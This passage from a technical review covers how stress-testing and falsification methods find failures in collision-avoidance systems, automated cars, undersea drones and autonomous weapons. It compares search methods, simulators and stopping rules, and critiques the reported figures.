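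Pilot behavior affected the overall risk more than any other factor, and far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa. Responding slowly could even be worse than not responding. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 450 feet apart when one pilot ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded late instead, ACAS Xa reversed its advisory just as the pilot began to follow the first one, and an NMAC followed. An AST search that included pilot delay among its disturbances would be well suited to finding such cases.

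### Smaller aircraft and the wait for adoption

NASA and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory later used AST on ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues defined failure as two aircraft coming within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. They replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which performed significantly better. They argue that AST is especially suited to independent testing, which is supposed to find problems the experts did not foresee. Monte Carlo tests often need an expert to direct them toward likely problems.

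ACAS X has been slow to reach airliners. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but the agency had not certified a unit by September 2023, according to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). European law has let airliners carry ACAS Xa in place of the older system since March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported.

In January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, although TCAS worked as designed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overview of ADS-B and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that, in simulations, equipping a helicopter with a developmental rotorcraft version of the newer ACAS X reduced the risk of an NMAC by more than half.

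The NTSB has since recommended ACAS X for every new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. In November 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed in principle to require receivers that show pilots the positions broadcast by nearby aircraft. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) mentions no requirement for ACAS X in the deal.

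## Failure search for automated vehicles

A search agent that controls a pedestrian or an oncoming driver can easily cause collisions, but engineers learn nothing about the car's software from most of them. Researchers who adapted AST from aircraft to cars had to decide which collisions were worth investigating.

### The crosswalk tests

Koren and colleagues were the first to adapt AST to driving. They tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car ran a modified Intelligent Driver Model, which treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle to stop behind and ignored anyone still on the pavement. The search agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. In the disturbance model, pedestrians on average kept walking in a straight line.

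The researchers compared tree search to a neural network in three scenarios. Scores closer to zero indicate more likely collisions, but the scores are a proxy for likelihood and can't be converted into probabilities.

| Scenario | Tree search | Tree search, sensor noise removed | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m from the centre of the car's lane | −131 | −71 | −62 |
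| One pedestrian, starting 4 m away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | −161 | −104 | −52 |

The network scored better than tree search every time, but sensor noise explains much of the gap. Tree search draws its disturbances from random seeds, so every measurement contained a small error that lowered the reward slightly. The network learned to leave the noise out. Real sensors are noisy, so leaving it out does not make the network's collisions more realistic.

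Koren and colleagues also report that the network needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as the tree search. This is true of the first and third scenarios, but in the second the network needed 43% as many. They calculated the tree search figures by multiplying the average for one run by 100, to allow for repeated runs. In the second scenario, a single tree search took about 18,500 steps on average to reach a collision, while the network used 800,000.

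The second scenario was the only one that exposed a fault in the car. The pedestrian did almost nothing unusual, so the scenario scored −1.7. The car ignored the pedestrian until they entered the road, and by then it had too little time to brake. The researchers suggested that the car should also watch for people beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and the researchers saw nothing in those collisions that would help an engineer improve the car.

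This problem was severe in later tests. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) used AST to find 25 failures in scenarios with two cars and two pedestrians. A pedestrian caused all 25, typically by moving up to a car that had already stopped.

### Deciding which crashes count

An oncoming car could swerve into an automated vehicle's lane when the two are 15 metres apart and each is travelling at 25 miles per hour. If neither braked, they would meet two-thirds of a second later. Each car needs about 9 metres to stop under hard braking, so they would collide even if both braked instantly.

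AST penalises improbable behaviour to keep trivial crashes out of the results, but this works only while the car has flaws that are more likely to appear than those crashes. If the disturbance model gives the swerve a probability of one in a million, and a software flaw appears only after three separate disturbances that each have a probability of one in a thousand, the flaw has a probability of one in a billion and the search returns the swerve. As engineers repair the more likely flaws, the unavoidable crashes move to the top of the results.

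Testers can instead require other road users to obey rules. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tested a car turning left onto a busier road. The other cars followed right-of-way rules but could deviate from their usual behaviour. At each 0.18-second step, a car had a 1% chance of speeding up moderately and a 0.1% chance of switching its turn signal on or off. In one failure, the car under test pulled out because it predicted that it had time to cross, but another car then sped up.

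No disturbance in this simulator moves a car sideways out of its lane. This rules out trivial crashes caused by last-moment swerves, but also swerves that begin 60 metres away, when good software ought to be able to avoid a crash. The researchers had no traffic data for setting the probabilities of disturbances, so they simply made larger deviations less likely.

A third approach lets other road users do anything but counts only the collisions for which the car is to blame. Corso, Du and colleagues took their definition of blame from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules under which no collisions occur if everyone follows them. RSS defines a safe gap lengthwise and another sideways. For two cars heading towards each other, with no delay in responding, the safe lengthwise gap is the sum of their stopping distances:

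d = v₁²/(2b) + v₂²/(2b)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds and b is the braking rate. The researchers set b to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which gives a gap of about 18 metres at 25 miles per hour. Allowing each car half a second to respond raises the gap to about 31 metres, so the choice of response time affects who gets the blame.

A situation is dangerous when both gaps are too small, and each car must then respond properly. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise gap, the car has to brake. If it was the sideways gap, the car only has to stop moving sideways. The researchers counted a collision as a failure only if the car had responded improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. (Their formula also uses this fraction to guide the search, but as printed it lowers the reward when the car behaves worse, so the sign is presumably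 a misprint.)

Under the standard reward, the search mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault, such as a pedestrian walking into its side. Under the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

In the swerve example, the cars are already less than 18 metres apart when the other driver swerves, so the sideways gap is the last to become unsafe. The software is blameless as long as it drives straight ahead, even if it never brakes. The search would therefore discard the crash. That is reasonable when nobody could have prevented the crash, but a car that doesn't brake still has a fault worth repairing.

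Testers who want to prevent crashes rather than assign blame can choose to count only avoidable collisions. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes CCTest, a method that uses braking distances and acceleration limits to calculate the hardest situations a car could still handle, then checks whether the software handles them. CCTest would exclude a swerve at 15 metres but include one just far enough away that a perfect response would avoid a crash. If the calculation is right, a crash in that test would reveal a shortcoming in the software. The tester still has to decide which responses to allow, because steering onto an empty verge may prevent a crash that braking cannot.

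The last option is to compare the car with a competent reference driver. The tester replays each failure with this driver in control and keeps only those the driver avoids, much as the differential search kept encounters in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A driver who needs a second to react would not have braked before the swerving car hit, so that crash would not count. The weakness of this test is that it discards crashes that only a machine could have prevented, since software can react faster than people.

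*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study at nine companies. One manager described human driving statistics as a higher standard than the fixed scenarios used for certification. But these statistics are averages, so testers need a simulated driver to judge a single crash, and someone has to choose how quickly and how well that driver reacts.

I would combine two of these tests: avoidability to decide whether a crash deserves attention, and likelihood to decide which crash to examine first.

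 All of these filters assume that nobody swerves on purpose, so they can mislead when the other driver is an enemy.

Some useful failures can be found without a filter. When Corso, Du and colleagues rewarded failures that differed from those already found, 10 of the 25 were not a pedestrian's fault. In four of these, the lead car braked too little for someone on the crosswalk, and in the other six, the second car followed too closely.

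Testers can also search for failures other than collisions. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the route-planning part of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They started the one other vehicle at a safe distance and speed, and counted it as a failure if the car got stuck or did not complete its trip. Their 20,635 tests produced 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 causes. At least 407 of the 520 were not collisions, so another driver's recklessness cannot have caused them. In one, the car could not change lanes because the lane centres on the map were 3.88 metres apart and the software allowed at most 3.8.

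Some of the collisions were clearly avoidable. In one case, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 metres ahead and could have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but a routine that smooths the ride prevented full braking. Another 20 hazardous behaviours were collisions with a vehicle cutting in. The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared.

### Finding failures in a cheap simulator first

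Realistic simulators model sensors and vehicle physics in detail, so a single test can take minutes, and reinforcement learning may need thousands of tests. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searched for failures in a faster, less detailed simulator first. They then adapted those failures to a realistic simulator using the backward algorithm, the refinement stage of the earlier Go-Explore tests.

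The algorithm starts from a failure in the low-fidelity simulator and replays most of it in the high-fidelity one. A neural network takes control 10 steps before the end and learns to cause a collision from there. Once it succeeds, training moves to a point four steps earlier, and this repeats back to the start. The network has to learn only a few new steps at a time, and it can depart from the original failure where the simulators differ. If training moves back five times in a row without a collision, the algorithm rejects the failure as a product of the low-fidelity simulator.

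The researchers tried this on the crosswalk, with four differences between the simulators. The table counts simulation steps until the first failure.

| What the cheap simulator simplified | Direct search, expensive steps | Backward algorithm, expensive steps | Cheap steps used first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 25,600 |
| Rounded positions and speeds | 46,800 | 13,320 | 57,200 |
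| No filtering of sensor noise | 44,800 | 18,600 | 112,000 |
| Much simpler perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | 100,000 |

The backward algorithm needed between 4.7% and 44.1% as many steps in the high-fidelity simulator as direct search. Starting from the network already trained in the low-fidelity simulator reduced this percentage in two of the first three cases, to as little as 6.1%, but in other trials the search sometimes found no failure.

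These savings don't count the low-compute steps. In the third case, the researchers ran 112,000 low-compute steps to avoid 26,200 high-compute ones, which saves compute overall only if a low-compute step takes less than about a quarter as much as a high-compute one. They also report a single figure for each case and don't indicate how much it would vary between runs.

They then tried DriveSim, a realistic simulator made by NVIDIA. The backward algorithm found a failure in 4,060 steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days. They did not run a direct search for comparison, and the car still used the simple driving model.

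The method's main weakness is that it starts from failures found in the low-fidelity simulator. A flaw in the car's camera software will not appear in a simulator that does not model cameras, and the researchers acknowledge that the method may steer the search away from such failures.

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) choose a simulator separately for each test. They first ran 592 scenarios in two simulators, one needing little compute and the other much more, and trained a classifier to predict when the two would agree on whether the car failed. A genetic algorithm then generated new scenarios. If the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence, they ran the scenario in the simulator that needed less compute. Otherwise, they used the other one.

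In the same amount of time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many failures as a search that used only the slow simulator, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. The researchers confirmed the failures in the slow simulator, not on a road.

On FrenetiX, one of the two driving systems tested, most of the improvement came from using a mix of simulators, and the rest came from using the classifier to choose between them. The method found about 44 failures per run, compared with 16 using the compute-intensive simulator alone. The researchers report a 22% improvement over choosing the simulator at random, which implies that random choice would have found about 36.

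The faster simulators were also poor substitutes for the slower ones. The two gave the same result in 62% to 79% of scenarios, depending on the driving system, but the car passed in almost all of those. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. When the researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the faster simulator and reran them in the slower one, 20% failed in an emergency-braking scenario and 16% failed with FrenetiX.

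### What carmakers make of it

Song, Nouri and colleagues presented 17 research methods to 21 practitioners at one carmaker. Sixteen of the methods generate dangerous scenarios. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant and said the company already used techniques similar to some of them. They preferred methods that draw on real traffic data, and doubted those that only try to make the car break a requirement, because the resulting scenarios may be implausible.

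Practical obstacles also mattered. Many of the company's scenarios were recordings of real drives, which its tools could not freely alter, so a search agent would have had little to vary. Several methods chained so many programs that the practitioners expected trouble fitting them into their existing tools.

### Whether simulated failures happen on real vehicles

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can be wrong. It can produce a false alarm, which is a simulated failure that does not happen in reality, or create false confidence by missing a failure that does happen.

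In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked for both with a full-size car running Apollo. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test track in a simulator and had the car turn right while a pedestrian hesitated in the road. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% brought the centre of the car within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the researchers defined as unsafe. They then staged seven of the tests on the real track with a pedestrian dummy, repeating each several times.

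| Result in simulation | Tests staged | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 |

If the simulator's result were unrelated to the track result, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. However, that calculation treats the runs as independent, and all eight runs in the first row come from only two tests. The results are good evidence that simulated failures can recur on a real car, but they don't establish how often.

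The same outcome in simulation and on the track may also have different causes. In the track collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the car kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going ahead. Engineers would need to compare the software's internal records from simulation and the track to know whether the same flaw was responsible in both.

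Later work suggests that perception is harder to simulate than vehicle motion. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small model vehicle on indoor tracks and compared it with a simulated copy. Differences in what the sensors detected changed the vehicle's behaviour more than differences in how the vehicle moved. Tests that added virtual obstacles to real camera images came closest to the fully real runs.

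Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day just to set up theirs. An easier check is to repeat each failure in other simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three simulators used. This should remove many false alarms, but some could remain if the simulators share the same simplification. The rule would also discard real failures that only the most realistic simulator can reproduce.

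Repeating simulated failures on the track also doesn't detect false confidence, because it leaves out any failure that the simulator missed. Fremont and colleagues caught one such case only because they also staged tests that the car had passed in simulation. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run of the same test.

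## Choosing the next test and knowing when to stop

Military test ranges can run very few live trials of a new underwater drone, and even a simulated mission may take hours, so testers need to choose each test carefully. One way to do this is to fit a statistical model to the results so far and run the test that the model predicts will be most informative.

### A planning tool for test ranges

APL built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) for US military test ranges and installed it at the Navy's undersea warfare centre in Keyport, Washington. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes how RAPT looks for *performance boundaries*, places where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in how well the vehicle performs.

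In their example, an undersea vehicle must cross a 2-kilometre area to a goal and then reach a separate recovery point before its battery runs out. RAPT sets the east-west and north-south positions of three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, so a test is a list of six numbers. If the vehicle estimates that its battery will not last, it abandons the goal and heads for the recovery point. A test has four possible outcomes: the vehicle reaches both points, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither. The researchers deliberately gave the vehicle naive software so that there would be boundaries between outcomes to find.

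RAPT runs some random tests and fits a Gaussian process to the results. For any untried arrangement of obstacles, this model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which increases with the arrangement's distance from those already tested. The tester chooses the formula that determines how quickly σ increases with distance. Moss and colleagues, who used a Gaussian process on their runway detector, assumed that the correlation between two conditions falls as e^(−distance/ℓ), where ℓ is a fixed length. The correlation is then 0.37 for conditions ℓ apart and 0.05 for conditions 3ℓ apart.

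RAPT next gives each candidate test an information score:

information = |slope of μ|^g · σ^v

A steep slope suggests a boundary, and a large σ means no tests have been run nearby. The settings g and v control the balance between the two. Suppose candidate A has a slope of 8 and a σ of 0.1, while B has a slope of 2 and a σ of 0.5. If g and v are both 1, A scores 0.8 and B scores 1.0, so RAPT explores the less tested area around B. If g is 2, with v still at 1, A scores 6.4 and B scores 2, so RAPT refines the boundary near A.

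RAPT runs the best-scoring candidates, refits the model and repeats. As tests accumulate along one boundary, σ falls there and the search moves elsewhere.

The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so fitting ten times as many tests takes a thousand times as long. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) therefore replaces the Gaussian process with a simpler rule based on each candidate's nearest neighbours among the completed tests. The rule multiplies the variation in the neighbours' results by their distance from the candidate. It keeps the same trade-off and can handle hundreds of thousands of tests.

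### Locating the boundaries

After the search, RAPT sorts the tests by outcome. If the scores are continuous, such as the fuel remaining, it uses mean-shift clustering, which groups scores around the values where they are most concentrated. A second algorithm, DBSCAN, then divides each group into regions of tests that lie close together. It doesn't require the number or shape of the regions to be set in advance. Finally, RAPT matches each test with the nearest one that had a different outcome. If the two are close enough, they form a *boundary pair*.

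Mullins and colleagues checked this procedure on mathematical functions with known boundaries. On a function with sharp steps, the mean-shift version identified 88% of the tests near a boundary, with no false positives. On a function that also had gradual slopes, only half of the tests it identified were near a boundary.

One boundary pair in Mullins's thesis comes from a harder mission with 18 variables. The vehicle had to survey several areas, surface to transmit data during a set window and stay out of a forbidden zone. The two missions in the pair were nearly the same, but one had a shorter transmission window. With the longer window, the vehicle used so much energy trying to get around a barrier that it could not finish its work, though it returned safely. With the shorter window, it left the barrier sooner and finished the work, but later got trapped and had to cross the forbidden zone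 to get home.

A search for the worst case would probably have returned a mission in which the vehicle failed at everything. Engineers expect failure when all the conditions are bad, and that result wouldn't show which condition mattered. The boundary pair points to the transmission window as the likely cause. The range can check this in the water, since the vehicle should behave differently in the two missions. Mullins adds that some failures occur far from the worst conditions, and that tests near a boundary are useful for comparing software versions because they are the most sensitive to changes in the software.

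Live tests right on a boundary are hard to interpret, however. Currents vary and the vehicle's estimate of its position drifts, so the same mission can end differently on two days. Mullins therefore recommends pairs that straddle the boundary without being too close together. Random failures also cause trouble in simulation, where a single unexplained failure among successes looks like a boundary and the search wastes tests around it.

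RAPT's information score also ignores how likely a scenario is. Moss and colleagues include likelihood by using three rules in each round:

- test where the model is uncertain and the conditions are likely;
- test near the predicted boundary, where the estimated chance of failure is one half;
- draw a test from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its likelihood.

The first two rules give likelihood less weight as the search goes on, so that it eventually covers unusual conditions too.

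### How many tests the model saves

The usual alternative is a space-filling design, which spreads tests evenly without using earlier results. *Latin hypercube sampling*, for example, divides the range of each variable into as many slices as there are tests and puts one test in each slice. Mullins and colleagues compared it with RAPT's search on their mathematical functions, measuring precision and coverage. Precision is the share of tests that land within 5% of a known boundary, and coverage is the share of the boundary that has a test within 1%. RAPT's search did better on both and reached nearly full coverage in less than half as many tests, though the article gives no percentages for either measure.

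Mullins's thesis gives figures for a different space-filling design, the Sobol sequence. The table shows how many tests each method needed to cover 90% of the boundaries.

| Function | Sobol sequence | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, mixed slopes and steps | 800 | 700 | 700 |
| Two inputs, sharp steps | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three inputs, sharp steps | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |

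(The thesis also lists coverage after 1,000 tests on the two-input functions, but those figures are below 60% and contradict the ones above, so they may be a copying error.)

With three inputs, 12% of the first 3,000 tests chosen by the nearest-neighbour rule were near a boundary, compared with 3.5% for the Sobol sequence. But adding one input increased the number of tests needed more than twentyfold for every method.

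Mullins also compared the methods on a realistic problem, the 18-variable mission, running about 850,000 valid simulations with each. The guided search collected at least 50% more tests on each of the rarer kinds of boundary, but its boundary pairs were only 4% to 8% closer together. It would probably have done worse without a correction that gives less weight to variables with little effect on the outcome. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant variables to a test function, precision fell by about 90% without this correction and by about 15% with it.

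### What each kind of search needs

Mullins objects to global optimisers such as genetic algorithms because they need a score designed for each system and because they refine one bad region instead of surveying them all.

RRT-REX, a *tree-growing planner* that Mullins describes, grows a tree of partial simulations and tries to spread its branches over the states the system can reach. This approach requires a simulator that can resume from an earlier state, which many black-box simulators cannot do.

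The *cross-entropy method* draws a batch of tests from a probability distribution, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts the distribution towards them and draws again. It needs a score that measures how close each test came to failure. If a system fails once in 110,000 runs and the simulator reports only pass or fail, a batch of 1,000 runs has less than a 1% chance of containing a failure, so the method usually has nothing to shift the distribution towards.

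| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimisation | A score that ranks safe runs | Settles in one region; stalls when the score is flat |
| Tree-growing planner | A simulator that can resume, and a measure of distance between states | Hidden states; many variables |
| Cross-entropy | A graded score and many runs | Rare failures with a pass-or-fail signal |
| Bayesian search with a Gaussian process | An assumption about how smoothly results vary | Many variables or tests; failures too narrow to show up in nearby results |

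Bayesian search works best with slow simulators, because it makes good use of a small number of runs. With a fast simulator, fitting its model can take longer than running more tests.

### Results from the falsification competition

Developers compare falsification tools at ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for software that tests and verifies systems combining physical motion with digital control. According to *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), entrants run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations for an organiser to check. Each tool gets ten attempts at every specification, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt.

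Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared their language-model falsifier with the 2025 competition results. FReaK, which like RAPT learns a model from past runs, was the best competition tool on 20 of the 21 specifications they compared, and it found a counterexample in every attempt on those 20. FReaK did not enter in 2026 (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*), so that year's winners did not compete against it.

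Many of the benchmarks are easy. Uniform random sampling succeeded in all ten attempts on 12 of the 21 specifications, so a tool's success on those is weak evidence that it searches well. Some entries also rely on a lot of inside knowledge. ATheNA's manual scores were written by reverse-engineering the benchmark models. For one specification about gears, engineers had done most of the searching before the tool ran, because it does not use the automatic score and steers the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%.

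The language model gpt-5-mini found a counterexample with its first simulation in every attempt on six specifications. On three of these, random sampling found none in ten attempts. One of those three was the car's speed limit of 120, which random settings rarely break because exceeding it requires nearly full throttle and almost no braking.

The model did much worse on a neural network that controls the position of a magnet. It found a counterexample in one attempt out of ten, with a limit of 100 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time and needed 38.6 simulations on average. The lower limit does not explain the gap. At that average, random sampling would find a failure within 100 simulations about 93% of the time:

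1 − (1 − 1/38.6)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

The language model's guesses were worse than chance, perhaps because it kept trying inputs that seemed sensible. Testers who use a language model should make some of their tests random. Using one is also worthwhile only when the simulator is slow, since gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds per simulation on the car benchmark.

### When a search finds nothing

On a steam condenser controlled by a neural network, neither gpt-5-mini nor random sampling found a violation in any attempt. FReaK found one every time, after 45 simulations on average. Testers who used only gpt-5-mini or random sampling would have reported no failures in a system that has them.

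A search may find no failures for three reasons. The system may never fail. It may fail only from starting states or under disturbances that the test did not allow. Or the search may have missed a failure that was possible under the test's conditions.

More searching cannot reveal a failure that the test's starting state or limits on disturbances rule out. For example, one version of ARCH-COMP's car benchmark lets the throttle and brake change abruptly only once every five seconds. If the car fails only when the driver stamps on the brake twice in two seconds, no tool will find that failure. Testers have to vary the starting states and loosen the limits on the disturbances, then search again.

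How much reassurance an empty search gives depends on its *power*, the chance that it would have found a failure if there was one within reach. Let π be the probability, before testing, that there is such a failure, and w the power of the search. By Bayes' rule, the probability after an empty search is

π(1 − w) / [π(1 − w) + (1 − π)]

If π is 50% and w is 0.9, the probability falls to 9%. If w is 0.1, roughly what gpt-5-mini achieved on the magnet controller, it falls only to 47%, so the search was hardly worth running.

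Testers can estimate w by running the same search on a version of the system with known faults. The estimate will be too high if the known faults are easier to find than the real ones, but it is better than no estimate. Sitorus and colleagues describe a convention under which a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure, which amounts to assuming that w is 1. The tools that Formica and colleagues describe avoid this assumption by reporting only that they found no failure within the time budget.

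### Coverage and stopping rules

A *coverage measure* shows how much of the scenario space the tests have reached. The simplest one divides the range of each variable into slices, which splits the space into cells, and counts the cells that contain a test. Six variables with ten slices each give a million cells, which a fast simulator can fill. With Mullins's 18 variables there are 10¹⁸ cells, and 883,000 simulations can reach at most about one in a trillion of them. Even if each range is only cut in half, there are 262,144 cells, or about three simulations per cell.

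High coverage of a large space is therefore possible only if most variables hardly matter, or if testers measure something smaller, such as the number of different outcomes or kinds of failure. Counting these also corrects for searches that find the same failure hundreds of times, but the count depends on which failures the clustering algorithm groups together.

Most searches stop at the first failure or when the budget runs out. Stopping at the first failure makes sense for a developer who will fix it and test again, but not for a test range that has to describe everything a vehicle does badly. When a search stops because the budget ran out, testers can't tell from that which failures remain.

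If tests are chosen at random, testers can use a better stopping rule, based on the Good-Turing estimate. The chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 2,000 random tests reveal five kinds of failure, two of which appeared only once, that chance is about one in 1,000. Testers can then decide whether to run another 1,000 tests to find, on average, about one more kind.

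This estimate does not hold for a guided search, because earlier results influence which tests it runs. A Bayesian search could instead stop when σ is small everywhere. But σ depends on the assumed smoothness, so the search can miss a failure much narrower than ℓ even when σ is small. A sensible compromise is to run the guided search until it stops finding new kinds of failure, then use random tests to look for any it missed.

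### Learning from weaker versions

When a system fails very rarely, a search has almost no failures to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by using failures from earlier in the system's training, when it failed more often.

Researchers at DeepMind tested two kinds of simulated agent trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical fully trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. If testers then ran 300,000 more episodes at random, they would still have about a 7% chance of seeing no falls.

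The researchers used records from the agent's training to train a neural network to predict the probability of failure. Its inputs were the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial pose, and how far the agent's training had progressed. To test the final agent, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

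| | Random testing, median episodes to a failure | Guided testing, median episodes to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network.

The search uses only the order in which the network ranks starting conditions by risk, so the network's estimates of the final agent's failure rate can be wrong. Overestimating every risk a thousandfold, for example, would not change the order. But the network must correctly identify which conditions are dangerous, so the method works only if the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

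A simpler method is to replay the exact starting conditions that caused failures in training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle every case it had failed in training but still fell in others.

Uesato and colleagues also used the network for importance sampling, to estimate how often the agents fail. If f(**x**) is the chance of failure from starting condition **x**, the most efficient distribution to sample from is proportional to

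√f(**x**) · p(**x**)

A 95% chance of getting within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate required 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. This reduction is smaller than in the search for a single failure, because the estimate has to account for every kind of failure. If the network predicts too low a failure probability for one kind, the estimate will often be too low.

In another experiment, they tried to pick the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the agents had never failed, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The guided method exposed the weaker ones and selected an agent more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

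The method is weakest when late training introduces a new kind of failure. If a car learns to overtake only near the end of its training, the network has no earlier overtaking crashes to learn from. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at most doubles the amount of testing. Random tests would catch a new failure if it were common, but probably not if it were rare.

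## Specifying failure for an autonomous weapon

A simulator can detect when two aircraft come too close by comparing their positions. Judging whether a weapon attacked the wrong target also requires knowing who was there, what the operator had ordered and what the commander intended. Testers have to put this information into the simulation before a search agent can look for such failures.

American policy on these weapons is set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under its definition, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets on its own once someone has activated it. The directive is mainly meant to prevent *unintended engagements*, in which a weapon uses force against people or objects that its commander or operator did not mean to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the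 commander's intent and the rules of engagement allow. (Rules of engagement are a military's own orders about when its forces may use force.)

### Six kinds of failure

| Failure | What the simulator must know |
|---|---|
| Engaging a protected person or a friendly unit | Everyone's true status at each moment, including who has surrendered |
| Leaving the permitted area or time | The limits in the order, and where the munition really lands |
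| Continuing after an abort order | When the operator sent the order, when it arrived, and whether anything could still stop the munition |
| Failing to defend | Which approaching objects are real threats, and whether a good defence could have stopped them |
| Wasting munitions on decoys | Which objects are decoys, how they look to the weapon's sensors, and what will arrive later |
| A lawful, accurate shot that escalates a crisis | How the other side's leaders would interpret the shot |

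Area and time limits are the easiest to score, because the simulator tracks position and time. The specification should apply the area limit to the point of impact rather than the launcher's position, because a launcher 2 kilometres inside the boundary can fire a missile that lands 5 kilometres outside it.

A person's status is harder to score because it can change during a run. A soldier who surrenders becomes protected, and a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so. Not every civilian death is a violation, since the law of war permits some incidental harm. A search agent that minimised the distance between explosions and civilians would therefore return many lawful attacks.

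Firing at a decoy can be the right decision. Suppose an object approaching a ship has a 5% chance of being a real missile, a hit would cause $500 million of damage, and an interceptor that is sure to stop it costs $2 million. The expected damage is $25 million, so the ship should fire, even though 19 out of 20 such shots will hit decoys. The answer changes if the ship has four interceptors left and expects a larger attack within the hour. Testers can therefore judge whether a shot was wasted only by considering the remaining interceptors and the rest of the battle.

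Escalation does not fit the directive's central definition. If an operator meant to shoot down a reconnaissance drone and the weapon did so, the engagement was intended, even if the other government responded by bombing an airfield. To score escalation directly, testers would need a reliable model of how foreign leaders behave in a crisis, and nobody has one. They can test a substitute, such as a rule that the weapon must get human approval before firing within 20 kilometres of a border. The search will then find violations of that rule, but these may not be the shots that would start a war.

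### An abort order as a formula

In signal temporal logic, the language for requirements that unfold over time, the rule that a weapon must not fire after an abort order looks simple:

always ( abort → always not release )

The arrow means "if … then", and *release* is the moment when a munition leaves the weapon. The order and the release either happen or don't, so the formula has no natural margin for a search to reduce. Testers can instead use time as the margin, by subtracting the time of the last release from the time of the order. A weapon that last fired 8 seconds before the order scores 8, and one that last fired 2 seconds after it scores −2.

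A search agent that controls the timing of the order can exploit this score by sending the order just before the weapon fires. If the order takes half a second to arrive, firing 0.3 seconds after the operator sends it violates the formula, even though no weapon could have obeyed in time.

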